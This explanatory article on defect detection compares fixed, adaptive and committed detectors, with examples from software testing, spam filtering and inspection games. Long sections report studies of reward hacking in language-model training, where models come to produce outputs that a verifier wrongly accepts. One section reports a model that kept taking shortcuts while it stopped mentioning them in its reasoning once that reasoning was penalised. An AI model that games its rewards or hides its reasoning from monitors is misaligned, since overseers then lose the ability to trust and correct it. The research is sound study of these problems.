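# Fixed and Adaptive Detectors: What Determines the Rate of Undetected Defects

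## What are fixed and adaptive detectors, and how are undetected defects counted?

Most processes that produce work in large quantities include a check near the end. A software company tests its code, an email provider filters incoming mail, an immune system attacks cells it recognises as foreign, and an AI developer scores a model's answers during training. All of these checks miss some defects. How many they miss depends on how good the check is, whether the source of the work changes in response to the check, and whether the check then changes too.

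The *maker* is whatever produces the outputs, such as a programmer, a spammer, a parasite or an AI model in training. The *detector* is whatever accepts or rejects them, such as a test suite, a spam filter or a human rater. A *defect* is a fault in an output by the true standard, regardless of the detector's verdict, since a program can pass every test and still be the wrong program. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the course text of a board that certifies software testers, warns that a team can test all the specified requirements, fix every defect it finds, and still deliver a system that does not meet its users' needs.

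### The pesticide paradox

Testers usually call this problem the pesticide paradox, a name the software engineer Boris Beizer gave it in *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). Beizer's "First Law" is that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) provides some direct evidence for this. It covered several projects, most of them industrial, and compared human review, tests that run the program, and tools that scan the source code for suspicious patterns. The tools found only a subset of the kinds of defect that reviewers found, and the tests found completely different defects from the tools. A team that used only the tools or only the tests would therefore have missed defects that another method could find.

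Beizer concluded from this that test suites wear out. Programmers who get feedback on their bugs learn to avoid the kinds they know about, so a suite that used to catch many bugs comes to catch few. The better the feedback and the more responsive the programmers, the faster the suite wears out. The software does improve, but a team that keeps no statistics on its bugs cannot tell how worn its suite is, and its most thoroughly tested release may fail worse than any before it.

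Later accounts made the idea less precise. A 2009 post on the Google Testing Blog claimed that if testers spray the same field with the same poison often enough, "the remaining bugs will grow immune". ISTQB teaches that repeated tests become less and less effective at detecting new defects. It makes an exception for regression testing, in which a team reruns old tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. In *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), a working tester complained that the name now covers three unrelated things, of which only the last seemed a paradox: Beizer's warning against relying on a single method, the observation that rerunning a script finds fewer bugs, and a finding from agriculture that spraying can increase a pest by upsetting the balance between predators and prey.

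A bug in a program does not reproduce and cannot become immune to tests. If anything adapts to a test suite, it is the person or process that writes the code, and that response determines what kinds of defects remain.

### How makers respond

Some makers do not respond at all, and then the check only filters. Suppose a program contains 100 bugs and the test suite can expose 70 of them. The team runs the suite, fixes the 70, runs it again and finds nothing. The suite cannot detect the 30 bugs that remain. It now looks useless, but neither it nor the remaining bugs have changed, and the program has 70 fewer bugs than before. It would be a mistake to take the clean second run as proof that the program is sound, and the Google Testing Blog post warns about this false sense of thoroughness.

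Other makers change through selection, where whatever passes the check gets copied and the rest disappears. Real pests respond to pesticide this way. Susceptible insects die and resistant ones leave offspring, so after enough generations most of the population is resistant, without any planning. Unlike filtering, selection acts on a supply that renews itself. A program with 30 hidden bugs still has 30 tomorrow if nobody changes it, but a pest population can replace every insect it loses with a resistant one. The next section covers how hidden defects can grow under an unchanging check.

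Beizer's programmers don't fit neatly into either case. They drop the habits that cause bugs the tests catch and have no particular reason to drop the rest, which looks like selection. But because they also want the code to work, learning to avoid one kind of bug does not push them towards another, whereas it would if they cared only about passing the tests.

Finally, a maker may plan how to get past the check. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers did this. Early spam filters, which judged messages by their individual words, worked well at first. Spammers then added innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. Once filters could handle those tricks, spammers found new ones. The paper models a spammer who looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get a message accepted, and makes them only if they cost less than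 acceptance is worth. In this model, the spammer needs to alter only the features the filter measures, since nothing else affects its decision. The spammer can also disguise a message only so far, because a message altered so much that it no longer sells the product is worthless to its sender.

Dalvi and colleagues also distinguish this from ordinary drift, the change in data over time that would have happened with or without a filter. Learning methods built for drift do not account for changes that depend on the filter itself, which occur when a maker responds to it, whether through selection or by planning.

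### Fixed, adaptive and committed detectors

A *fixed detector* is one whose rule does not change in response to what the maker does, though it can vary in other ways. The Google Testing Blog post advises testers to change the order of their tests, the source of their data and the values they feed in, which may well expose bugs that an identical rerun would miss. But the detector is still fixed if these changes take no account of what the programmers have recently produced.

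An *adaptive detector* uses a rule that its owner or a learning procedure updates based on the maker's recent output. The standard example is a spam filter retrained each night on that day's mail.

A *committed detector* is a fixed detector whose designer chose the rule in advance with the maker's response in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the model and begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might admit children on that basis, but parents who learned of the rule could then fill an attic with unread books. In the formal game, a player named Jury publishes a rule, and a player named Contestant, who knows the rule, may alter the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will alter the input to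 turn a rejection into an acceptance if the cost is less than 2.

A made-up example shows how committing to a fixed rule can help. Suppose a household truly qualifies if it owned at least 50 books before it heard of the rule, and each extra book costs 0.1. If the school publishes a bar of 50, a household with 31 books buys 19 more for 1.9 and gets in, as does everyone between 31 and 49. If the school publishes a bar of 69, a household with 50 books can still reach it for 1.9, but one with 49 would have to spend the full 2.0 and does not bother. The rule now sorts everyone correctly, even though it never changes and everybody knows it. However, households with 50 to 68 books, which deserved to get in anyway, must now buy books they do not want.

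All of this assumes that the designer knows what a response costs the maker. Even then, the designer may be unable to find the best rule. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost functions, no efficient method can come reasonably close to it unless many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates both the game, in which the designer moves first, and this obstacle.

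Whether a detector that learns is adaptive in practice depends on how quickly it updates relative to the maker. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) use spam as an example in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* If a filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to find out what passes it and should write their emails accordingly. If the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours while spammers revise their emails once a week, each new batch spends nearly all of its week facing a filter that has already learned from it. By the same reasoning, a filter retrained monthly is adaptive against a maker that changes once a year but effectively fixed against one that changes daily.

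Reacting quickly does not guarantee the detector an advantage, however, because a maker that expects a quick reaction can deliberately provoke it. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the platform's pricing algorithm would register a shortage, then logged back on once fares had risen.

### Three ways of counting what gets through

"How many defects does the check miss?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can move apart. The *undetected rate* is the share of all outputs that are defective and accepted. The *escaped share* is the share of accepted outputs that are defective, which is what a user of the accepted work experiences. The *miss rate* is the share of defective outputs that the detector accepts. The same number, the count of defective outputs that pass, stands on top in all three fractions:

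- undetected rate = defective and accepted ÷ all outputs
- escaped share = defective and accepted ÷ all accepted outputs
- miss rate = defective and accepted ÷ all defective outputs

Suppose a maker produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are defective, and a detector passes 50 of those 200. Later, the maker produces another 1,000 outputs, of which 60 are defective, and the detector again passes 50 of the defective ones. The detector accepts every correct output both times.

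| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 200 | 60 |
| Defective and rejected | 150 | 10 |
| Defective and accepted | 50 | 50 |
| All accepted outputs | 850 | 990 |
| Undetected rate | 5% | 5% |
| Escaped share | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 83% |

The miss rate has risen sharply, the undetected rate is unchanged, and the escaped share has fallen slightly. All three figures are correct. The maker has stopped producing most of the defects that the detector could catch but still produces the ones it could not. This is a small example of Beizer's worn-out test suite.

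The undetected rate equals the share of outputs that are defective multiplied by the miss rate, which was 20% times 25% in the earlier period and 6% times 83% in the later one. A rising miss rate therefore doesn't raise the undetected rate if defects become rare fast enough. If the maker had produced 240 defective outputs and 200 had passed, the miss rate would also have been 83%, but the undetected rate would have been 20%. The escaped share also depends on how many correct outputs the detector rejects. If the detector in the earlier period had also rejected half of the 800 correct outputs, the escaped share would have risen from 5.9% to 11.1%, even though the same number of defects got through.

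In ordinary operation nobody can compute any of these rates, because the detector's owner knows how many outputs it rejected and accepted but not how many of the accepted ones were defective. A fall in rejections from 150 to 10 could mean that the maker produces fewer defects or that it has learned to produce defects the detector misses.

One way to solve this problem is to plant known faults and count how many the detector catches. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) did this in three open-source Python libraries, using the projects' own tests that exercise the altered functions. The tests demonstrably caught 30.3% of the planted faults in SciPy, 13.8% in Qiskit and 21.0% in pandas, and could have caught at most 57%, 34% and 41% respectively. They therefore missed between 43% and 70% in SciPy, 66% and 86% in Qiskit, and 59% and 79% in pandas. These miss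 rates are high for established projects, but they apply only to planted faults. If a project's programmers have already learned to avoid the mistakes that its tests catch, the tests will miss an even larger share of the faults the programmers introduce themselves.

### Training a model from feedback

The same vocabulary applies to training AI models from human feedback. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently and have it produce two or more answers to the same request. Human raters say which answer is better. Because raters are slow and expensive, the developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. It scores each answer, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a one-point lead means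 a 73% chance that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring one.

Researchers then train the first model, which they call the *policy*. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Here the policy is the maker, and the detectors are the raters and the reward model. Because the reward model imitates the raters, it has usually never learned to penalise faults that they consistently overlook. It scores answers rather than accepting or rejecting them, so counting the defects it misses requires a convention, such as treating every answer above a chosen score as accepted.

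For some tasks, developers can replace judgment with a *verifier*, an automatic check whose result is the reward. A verifier can be a set of unit tests for code or a comparison with the known answer for a mathematics problem. Fatigue and flattery do not affect it, but it checks only what its author wrote it to check. A program can pass unit tests without solving the problem if it recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

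Developers often subtract a penalty from the policy's reward that grows as the policy moves away from where it started, as measured by the *KL divergence*. To calculate it, they take each output that the trained policy produces, divide the probability that the trained policy gives it by the probability that the starting policy gave it, take the natural logarithm, and average the results. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and about 0.37 if a model that used to give two answers equally often now gives one of them nine times in ten. The penalty limits how far the policy can move toward answers that the reward model overrates, but it limits real improvements just as much.

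Training of this kind is a form of selection, and it can go wrong without any plan on the policy's part. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and training against that score then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper distinguishes this from a policy actively manipulating its reward model, which it judged the models in its experiments too weak to do, and it cautions that its results might not hold for models capable of it. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2022, so we can no longer assume that a policy in training is a maker that only undergoes selection.

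## What happens to undetected defects when the detector never changes?

When a model trains against a fixed detector, it produces fewer visible defects and more correct work, hidden defects, or both. The split between correct work and hidden defects depends mainly on how often each passes the detector.

### The mix of outputs that training favours

Developers who train with a KL penalty try to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has an exact formula, which can be derived in a few steps. Let π₀(y) be the probability of an output y under the starting policy, π(y) its probability under the trained policy, and r(y) its reward.

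Consider shifting a tiny amount of probability from an output b to an output a. Per unit shifted, the average reward changes by r(a) − r(b), and the penalty changes by β × [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))]. If the policy is already the best one, no shift in either direction can improve it, so these two changes must be equal. The quantity r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is therefore the same for every output, and rearranging it gives:

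π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's starting probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and then everything is rescaled. Z cancels out of any comparison between two outputs:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.2, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds relative to another by about 148, and an extra tenth of a point multiplies them by about 1.65.

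Suppose a policy starts out producing 70% correct work, 20% visible defects and 10% hidden defects. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0. Visible defects pass 10% of the time and hidden defects pass 90% of the time. The detector is inconsistent, like a rater whose attention varies, so the same output may pass one time and fail another. An output's average reward therefore equals its pass rate. Before training, the undetected rate is 20% × 0.1 + 10% × 0.9, or 11%.

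If correct work always passes, the formula multiplies its share by exp(5), or 148.4. It multiplies the share of visible defects by exp(0.5), or 1.65, and the share of hidden defects by exp(4.5), or 90.0. The three products are 103.9, 0.33 and 9.0. Dividing each by their total gives the new shares. If correct work passes only 80% of the time, its multiplier drops to exp(4), or 54.6, and the other two multipliers stay the same.

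| | Before training | After, if correct work always passes | After, if correct work passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 70% | 91.8% | 80.4% |
| Visible defects | 20% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Hidden defects | 10% | 8.0% | 18.9% |
| Undetected rate | 11% | 7.2% | 17.1% |
| Miss rate | 37% | 87% | 87% |

The miss rate rises sharply in both cases, as with Beizer's worn-out test suite, but the undetected rate falls by a third in one and rises by more than half in the other. The two cases differ only in how often the detector passes correct work. If correct work passes more often than hidden defects, it replaces most of the visible defects. If hidden defects pass more often, they increase relative to correct work for as long as training pushes the policy towards higher reward.

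The bad case would be hard to notice because correct work still rises from 70% to 80% of output, and the overall pass rate rises from 67% to 81%. Ordinary detectors can produce it. A rater who likes confidence may prefer a confident mistake to a hedged but accurate answer, and a test with a wrong expected value rejects correct programs and accepts any program that returns that value.

Hidden defects can also increase briefly in the good case. An output gains share as long as its reward is above the policy's current average. That average starts at 0.81, so hidden defects, with a reward of 0.9, gain share at first. The average passes 0.9 only when most of the visible defects have gone, and hidden defects then start to lose share. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, they would settle at 10.4% of output, slightly more than they began with. A small early rise in hidden defects is therefore a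 poor guide to where training ends.

### When the detector gives equal rewards

Unit tests are usually more consistent than a tired rater. If the tests never vary and a program always behaves the same way, the program either passes every time or fails every time. The pass rates of 10% and 90% are then the shares of outputs with visible and hidden defects that pass. Out of every 100 outputs, 81 pass and earn a reward of exactly 1: the 70 correct ones, 2 of the 20 with visible defects and 9 of the 10 with hidden defects.

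Any two of those 81 outputs have the same reward, and exp(0) is 1, so training leaves the ratio between them unchanged at any value of β. There are still 70 correct outputs for every 9 accepted hidden defects, and the escaped share stays at 11 ÷ 81, or 13.6%. The undetected rate, however, rises from 11% to 13.6%, because the 19 rejected outputs have almost disappeared and the 81 accepted ones now make up nearly all of the output. This happens even though the verifier accepts all correct work and training has created no new kind of defect.

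A weaker penalty has quite different effects in the three cases:

| Undetected rate | Inconsistent detector, correct work always passes | Inconsistent detector, correct work passes 80% of the time | Consistent detector, correct work always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| β = 1 | 10.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| β = 0.2 | 7.2% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| β = 0.05 | 1.7% | 46.2% | 13.6% |

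So whether harder training against a fixed detector increases undetected defects depends on how the detector rewards them. Harder training helps if hidden defects earn even slightly less reward than correct work, and does great damage if they earn slightly more. If the rewards are equal, the undetected rate can rise only as far as the detector's initial escaped share.

### Why real training can still shift the balance

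That ceiling assumes that training includes a KL penalty and reaches the best policy, and that it can set the probability of each output separately. Without the penalty, every policy that produces only accepted outputs earns the maximum reward, whether its outputs are all correct or all defective, so the outcome depends on the route that training takes. A neural network also cannot adjust outputs one at a time, because the same parameters influence all of them. Making one answer more likely also affects similar answers.

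In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out the consequences of training against a verifier that never changes. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training against a verifier. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, and they treat training as a smooth climb in the direction that raises reward fastest, without the randomness of real training. They call any defect the verifier accepts a "hack", even if it doesn't resemble a trick.

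Two quantities describe the state of training. The acceptance probability, p, is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward. The hacked share, q, is the same as the escaped share. The undetected rate is p × q, and the share of correct work is p × (1 − q).

Over a short stretch of training, a rise in the acceptance rate p increases correct work by (1 − q) times that rise, since that fraction of the newly accepted outputs would be correct if the mix stayed the same. A rise in q, the hacked share of accepted outputs, reduces correct work by p times that rise, because hacks displace correct outputs. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls between some two points in training if and only if, at some moment, the loss is larger than the gain. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 10%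 to 15%, correct work increases from 54% to 59.5% of all output. If the hacked share had instead risen to 30%, correct work would have fallen to 49%. The undetected rate rises from 6% to 10.5% in the first case and to 21% in the second, so it can worsen well before correctness starts to fall.

Their second result gives the condition for q to grow. For each group of outputs, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the (logarithm of the) group's probability fastest. Call this direction g for correct outputs, h for hacks and n for rejected outputs. The hacked share grows if and only if

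(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

where the dot multiplies two directions in a way that gives a positive number if they broadly agree and a negative one if they conflict.

Moya and colleagues call the first term "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs, so that learning to do the task better pushes the model towards hacks too. When it is negative, it holds hacks back. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. It arises because accepted hacks contribute to the direction of training in proportion to how common they already are. If nothing else changes, a larger share of hacks therefore strengthens the bias, which can make the share grow further.

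A simple policy with only three outputs shows how the terms compete. Suppose it has one correct output, one hack and one output that the verifier rejects, each with its own adjustable score that determines its probability. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows if q is above one half and shrinks if it is below. The correct output and the hack earn the same reward, but training reinforces the more common one more often. This doesn't contradict the KL formula, which describes where training ends when a penalty pulls the two outputs back to their original ratio. There is no such penalty here.

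When outputs share parameters, hacks can become dominant from a weaker starting position. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple policy with shared parameters, varying the share of outputs that were hacked at the start. When that share was 10%, both reward and correctness improved. At 30%, the hacked share and acceptance grew, while correctness rose for a while and then declined. At 50%, correctness declined throughout. The verifier was equally lenient in all three runs, so the outcomes differed because of the policy's starting mix.

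They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a deliberate loophole. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint always earned the reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

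The verifier ended up accepting 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. About half would have been correct if the equal ratio in the initial mixture had survived. The undetected rate was therefore around 97%, far above the ceiling the KL formula would have set. Copying is probably easier to learn than applying the rules, and it works on every prompt, so each success with it makes the next more likely. Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone is not, in general, enough to detect this kind of decline, as a later section discusses.

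### A leaky test suite in practice

Moya and colleagues planted the loophole themselves and made sure the model could already exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead studied a weak test suite that developers train on. MBPP is a collection of short Python programming tasks, each with about three tests. A later project, MBPP+, generated around 105 further tests per task. Zhang trained one copy of a model with the original tests as its reward and another with only the extra tests, keeping the 250 training tasks, the random seeds and the amount of computing the same. If the original tests miss defects that the extra ones would catch, and training amplifies those defects, the first copy should turn out worse.

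Zhang preregistered the method and the criteria for success for the main comparison. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 training steps for each reward. Zhang repeated the design with models of similar size from two other families, DeepSeek's and Meta's. Training used no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly held the models near their starting mix, and the formula above does not apply directly.

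The weak tests did almost no measurable harm to overall ability. On 292 tasks that the Qwen models had not trained on, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the extra tests did 0.20 percentage points better than those trained on the weak tests. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. If anything, the scoring should have favoured the models trained on the extra tests, since they had been trained on tests of the same sort. Both sets of models also improved on their starting point by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP tasks, so a failure to learn does not explain the small gap. However, the experiment could not reliably detect a true gap of between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, so it shows that any average loss was small but does not rule one out.

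The original tests overstated progress. Models trained on them collected 8.37 points more reward during training than the other group, but had no matching advantage on unseen tasks. A developer who compared the two runs by reward would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which test suite produced the better model.

### How many of the accepted programs were wrong

In the Qwen runs, around 15% of the programs that earned reward from the original tests failed the extra tests. Some of these failures may not be undetected defects, because the extra tests can also be wrong. In Zhang's early hand checks, 8 of the verdicts in a sample of 24 programs depended on faults in the tests themselves. Zhang therefore stopped sampling and audited all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs under written rules.

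The audit confirmed that 47.57% of the cases were truly wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases clustered in a limited number of tasks. The rest included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected, programs tested on inputs the task did not allow, differences over convention, and programs that ran out of time or memory. Under earlier versions of the rules, the share of real defects was 68.84% and then 59.91%, and it fell as Zhang found more reasons to excuse a program. The share was 45.37% for the DeepSeek family and 62.78% for the Llama family, although the Llama audit was the least thorough.

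Multiplying the two Qwen figures gives an escaped share of roughly 7%, the fraction of rewarded programs that were truly defective. This is less than half of what a simple comparison of the two test suites would suggest. In 12% to 14% of the answer groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones. The algorithm compares answers only within their group, so in those groups it reinforced only programs that the extra tests rejected.

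### The absence of growth

Despite this, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not clearly rise. In the Qwen runs, it averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. It was also flat in the Llama family and declined slightly in the DeepSeek family. These results are close to what the KL formula gives for equal rewards, even though the runs had no KL penalty.

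The errors in the wrong programs mostly predated training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from each untrained model and recorded how many of the passing ones failed the extra tests. This measurement predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward defective programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the Qwen family, where 1 would mean the same order. On tasks it flagged as likely to reward defective programs, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on other tasks. The untrained models also made the same characteristic mistakes. The wrong programs showed no sign of a common trick. In the task with the most confirmed defects, all 55 wrong programs were different.

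Because 400 steps may be too few for a bad habit to spread, Zhang reran the DeepSeek and Llama families for 800 steps, with three runs for each reward, and again found no growth in the share of groups where only false positives passed. The evidence is fairly convincing for DeepSeek, where the runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. It is much weaker for Llama, where the runs had roughly a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

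The undetected rate can rise even when the escaped share stays flat. If a policy passes more often while the same fraction of its passing programs are defective, accepted defects make up more of its total output. The longer Llama runs may show this. By one method of estimation, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones rose by 0.155 points per 100 steps as a share of all output, though by another method the rise might have been zero. Zhang attributes most of the rise to early training, when the overall pass rate was also climbing.

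Performance could also have suffered on particular tasks even though it didn't on average. On unseen tasks that the initial measurement had flagged as leaky, the Qwen models trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than the others. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the DeepSeek models showed a 1.39-point difference in the opposite direction. Zhang treats the finding as exploratory.

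### Why the two experiments came out differently

Correctness collapsed in the digit task but held up in Zhang's experiment, although both used a fixed verifier that rewarded accepted defects and correct work equally. The growth condition suggests some likely reasons, though Zhang did not measure its terms. Hack bias depends on how common hacks already are, and they made up half of the passing answers in the digit task's initial mixture but only about 7% of the passing Qwen programs. The digit task also offered a single shortcut that worked everywhere, whereas Zhang's models made varied, unrelated mistakes, so reinforcing one would not help on the next task. Finally, the digit model's acceptance rose to almost 100%, while Zhang's models improved by only a few points, which left far less opportunity for any bias to have an effect.

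Zhang compares the finding with a theory by Rad and colleagues, in which wrong answers die out as long as the verifier, on average, accepts correct work more often than incorrect work. MBPP's tests easily meet that condition. As the theory predicts, the defects did not increase, but in two of the three families they persisted instead of declining.

An average can mislead, however, if the errors are concentrated. In the invented example where correct work passed 80% of the time, only 37% of all defects passed before training, but that figure hid a 90% pass rate for the hidden defects, which nearly doubled their share. Zhang also cites similar results from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Systematic false positives caused anything from disappointing plateaus to collapse, and the damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate. Random errors are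 much less dangerous. According to Plesner and colleagues, training tolerates random mistakes in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss, since they average out. When a test accepts a particular wrong program, the error doesn't average out because the test accepts that program every time.

Zhang's result applies to a narrow setting. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks called for short programs, and the longest runs lasted 800 steps on the same 250 tasks. Models of that size may be able to find gaps in a test suite only by chance. Today's leading models can complete software projects that would take a person days, and longer programs have more places where a defect can go undetected. Zhang cites a measurement by Zhao and colleagues in which the gap between passing the checks and doing the job properly widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.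 Other experiments have found that models increasingly exploit written scoring guides as training continues. Zhang does not claim that the lack of growth would hold for larger models or longer training.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A fixed detector can shift the balance between visible and hidden versions of the same defect, as well as the balance between hidden defects and correct work. The KL formula clearly predicts that if the detector penalises only the defects it detects, hidden versions should become more common because they score higher.

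Google observed this by accident. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check whether a model solved the problem properly or took a shortcut to the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on one such model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the accident. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also reached the written reasoning, so a model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one.

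During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

Those last two figures are the miss rate for anyone who relies on the reasoning to spot shortcuts, and that rate more than tripled. If the number of shortcuts also rose 26%, as suspicious features did, the undetected rate roughly quadrupled. The 61% figure is less informative than it looks because it counts words. On the same assumption, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, so the model was mostly saying less about the shortcuts it still took.

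The run was small, and judging whether a solution contains a shortcut is an imperfect check. But in a comparable Google run, where whatever assigned the reward could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, and that the reasoning had been a better detector while nothing in training depended on it.

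## What undetected rate results when the detector responds to the maker?

When the detector is fixed, only the maker changes. If the detector's owner also responds, each side's best choice depends on the other's, so we look for an equilibrium. Game theorists have studied such contests as inspection games since the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from arms control to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

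*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control, where faults occur at random and no adversary acts strategically. In the easier case of quality control, suppose that inspecting an output costs 1 and always reveals whether it is defective, that the detector accepts whatever it does not inspect, and that each defect it accepts costs its owner 20. If 3% of outputs are defective, an inspection prevents an average loss of 0.6, which is less than it costs, so the owner should inspect nothing and the undetected rate is 3%. If 8% are defective, the average loss prevented rises to 1.6, so the owner should inspect everything and the undetected rate is zero. At a defect rate of 5%, the two options cost the same.

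### The inspection game

Now suppose the maker responds. It gains 1 from a defect that gets through, loses 4 if the detector catches it, and gets 0 for correct work. If the detector inspects nothing, the maker will produce only defects, which makes inspection worthwhile. If the detector inspects everything, the maker will produce no defects, which makes inspection wasteful. No pair of constant choices is stable, so at equilibrium the detector must choose at random which outputs to inspect, and the maker must choose at random which outputs to make defective.

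Let c be the cost of an inspection, L the loss from a missed defect, g the maker's gain from an undetected defect and f its loss from a detected one. A player will mix only if both of its options are equally good. This fixes the two rates:

- The detector's owner is indifferent when an inspection costs as much as it saves, so c = defect rate × L, and the defect rate is c/L.
- The maker is indifferent when a defect gains as much as it loses on average, so (1 − inspection rate) × g = inspection rate × f, and the inspection rate is g/(g + f).

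The undetected rate is the defect rate times the share of outputs that the detector does not inspect, or (c/L) × f/(g + f).

With c = 1, L = 20, g = 1 and f = 4, the maker makes 5% of outputs defective and the detector inspects 20%. The undetected rate is 4%, and the miss rate is 80%. The detector rejects only 1% of all outputs. Its owner pays 0.2 per output for inspections and loses another 0.8 to missed defects, for a total of 1.

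### Why a harsher penalty does not help

Raising the maker's penalty from 4 to 9 leaves the defect rate at 5% but lowers the inspection rate from 20% to 10%, so the undetected rate rises to 4.5%.

To see why, suppose the detector at first keeps inspecting 20% of outputs. A defect now loses the maker 1 on average, so it stops producing them. Inspections then find nothing, and the owner cuts them back. Once the inspection rate drops below 10%, the maker gains from defects again, and they return until they are common enough to make inspection worthwhile, which happens at 5%. The penalty changes the inspection rate that keeps the maker indifferent, but not the defect rate that keeps the owner inspecting. A very large penalty would push the undetected rate up toward 5%, because the detector would inspect almost nothing. Halving the maker's gain from a defect also raises the undetected rate, to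 4.4%, for the same reason.

Changing the detector's own costs does help. If an inspection costs 0.5, the defect rate falls to 2.5% and the undetected rate to 2%. Doubling the owner's loss from each missed defect has the same effect.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, argued that harsher sentences leave the crime rate unchanged at equilibrium and reduce police enforcement, so a government that wants less crime has to change police incentives. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, got the same result when each side is uncertain about the other and when there are more than two options. Other models of the same contest give different results.

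The undetected rate depends on who receives the penalty. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses ticket checks on public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. Passengers are indifferent about paying when the inspection rate equals the fare divided by the fine. The operator is indifferent about checking when the share of passengers without tickets equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.20 per check (invented figures), inspectors check 5% of passengers, and 2% travel without paying. Doubling the fine halves both rates and lowers the undetected rate from 1.9% to 1.0%. The higher fine reduces evasion because the operator receives it, which fits Tsebelis's advice to change the incentives of the police.

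Avenhaus compared this model with ticket inspection in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. At equilibrium, fines should have covered the cost exactly. The inspection rate was close to the model's recommended rate, but the checks were not fully random, and regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. The inspectors also made too little allowance for differences in how often, when and for how long people travelled. Low income from fines was therefore poor evidence that most people were paying, because it could also mean that the inspectors were checking the wrong passengers.

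### The value of commitment

The owner could instead announce an inspection rate and stick to it whatever the maker does. The result then depends on whether the rate is above or below the maker's break-even point. At 15%, the maker gains an average of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 from each defect, so it makes every output defective, and 85% of outputs are undetected defects. At 25%, it would lose an average of 0.25 on each defect, so it makes none.

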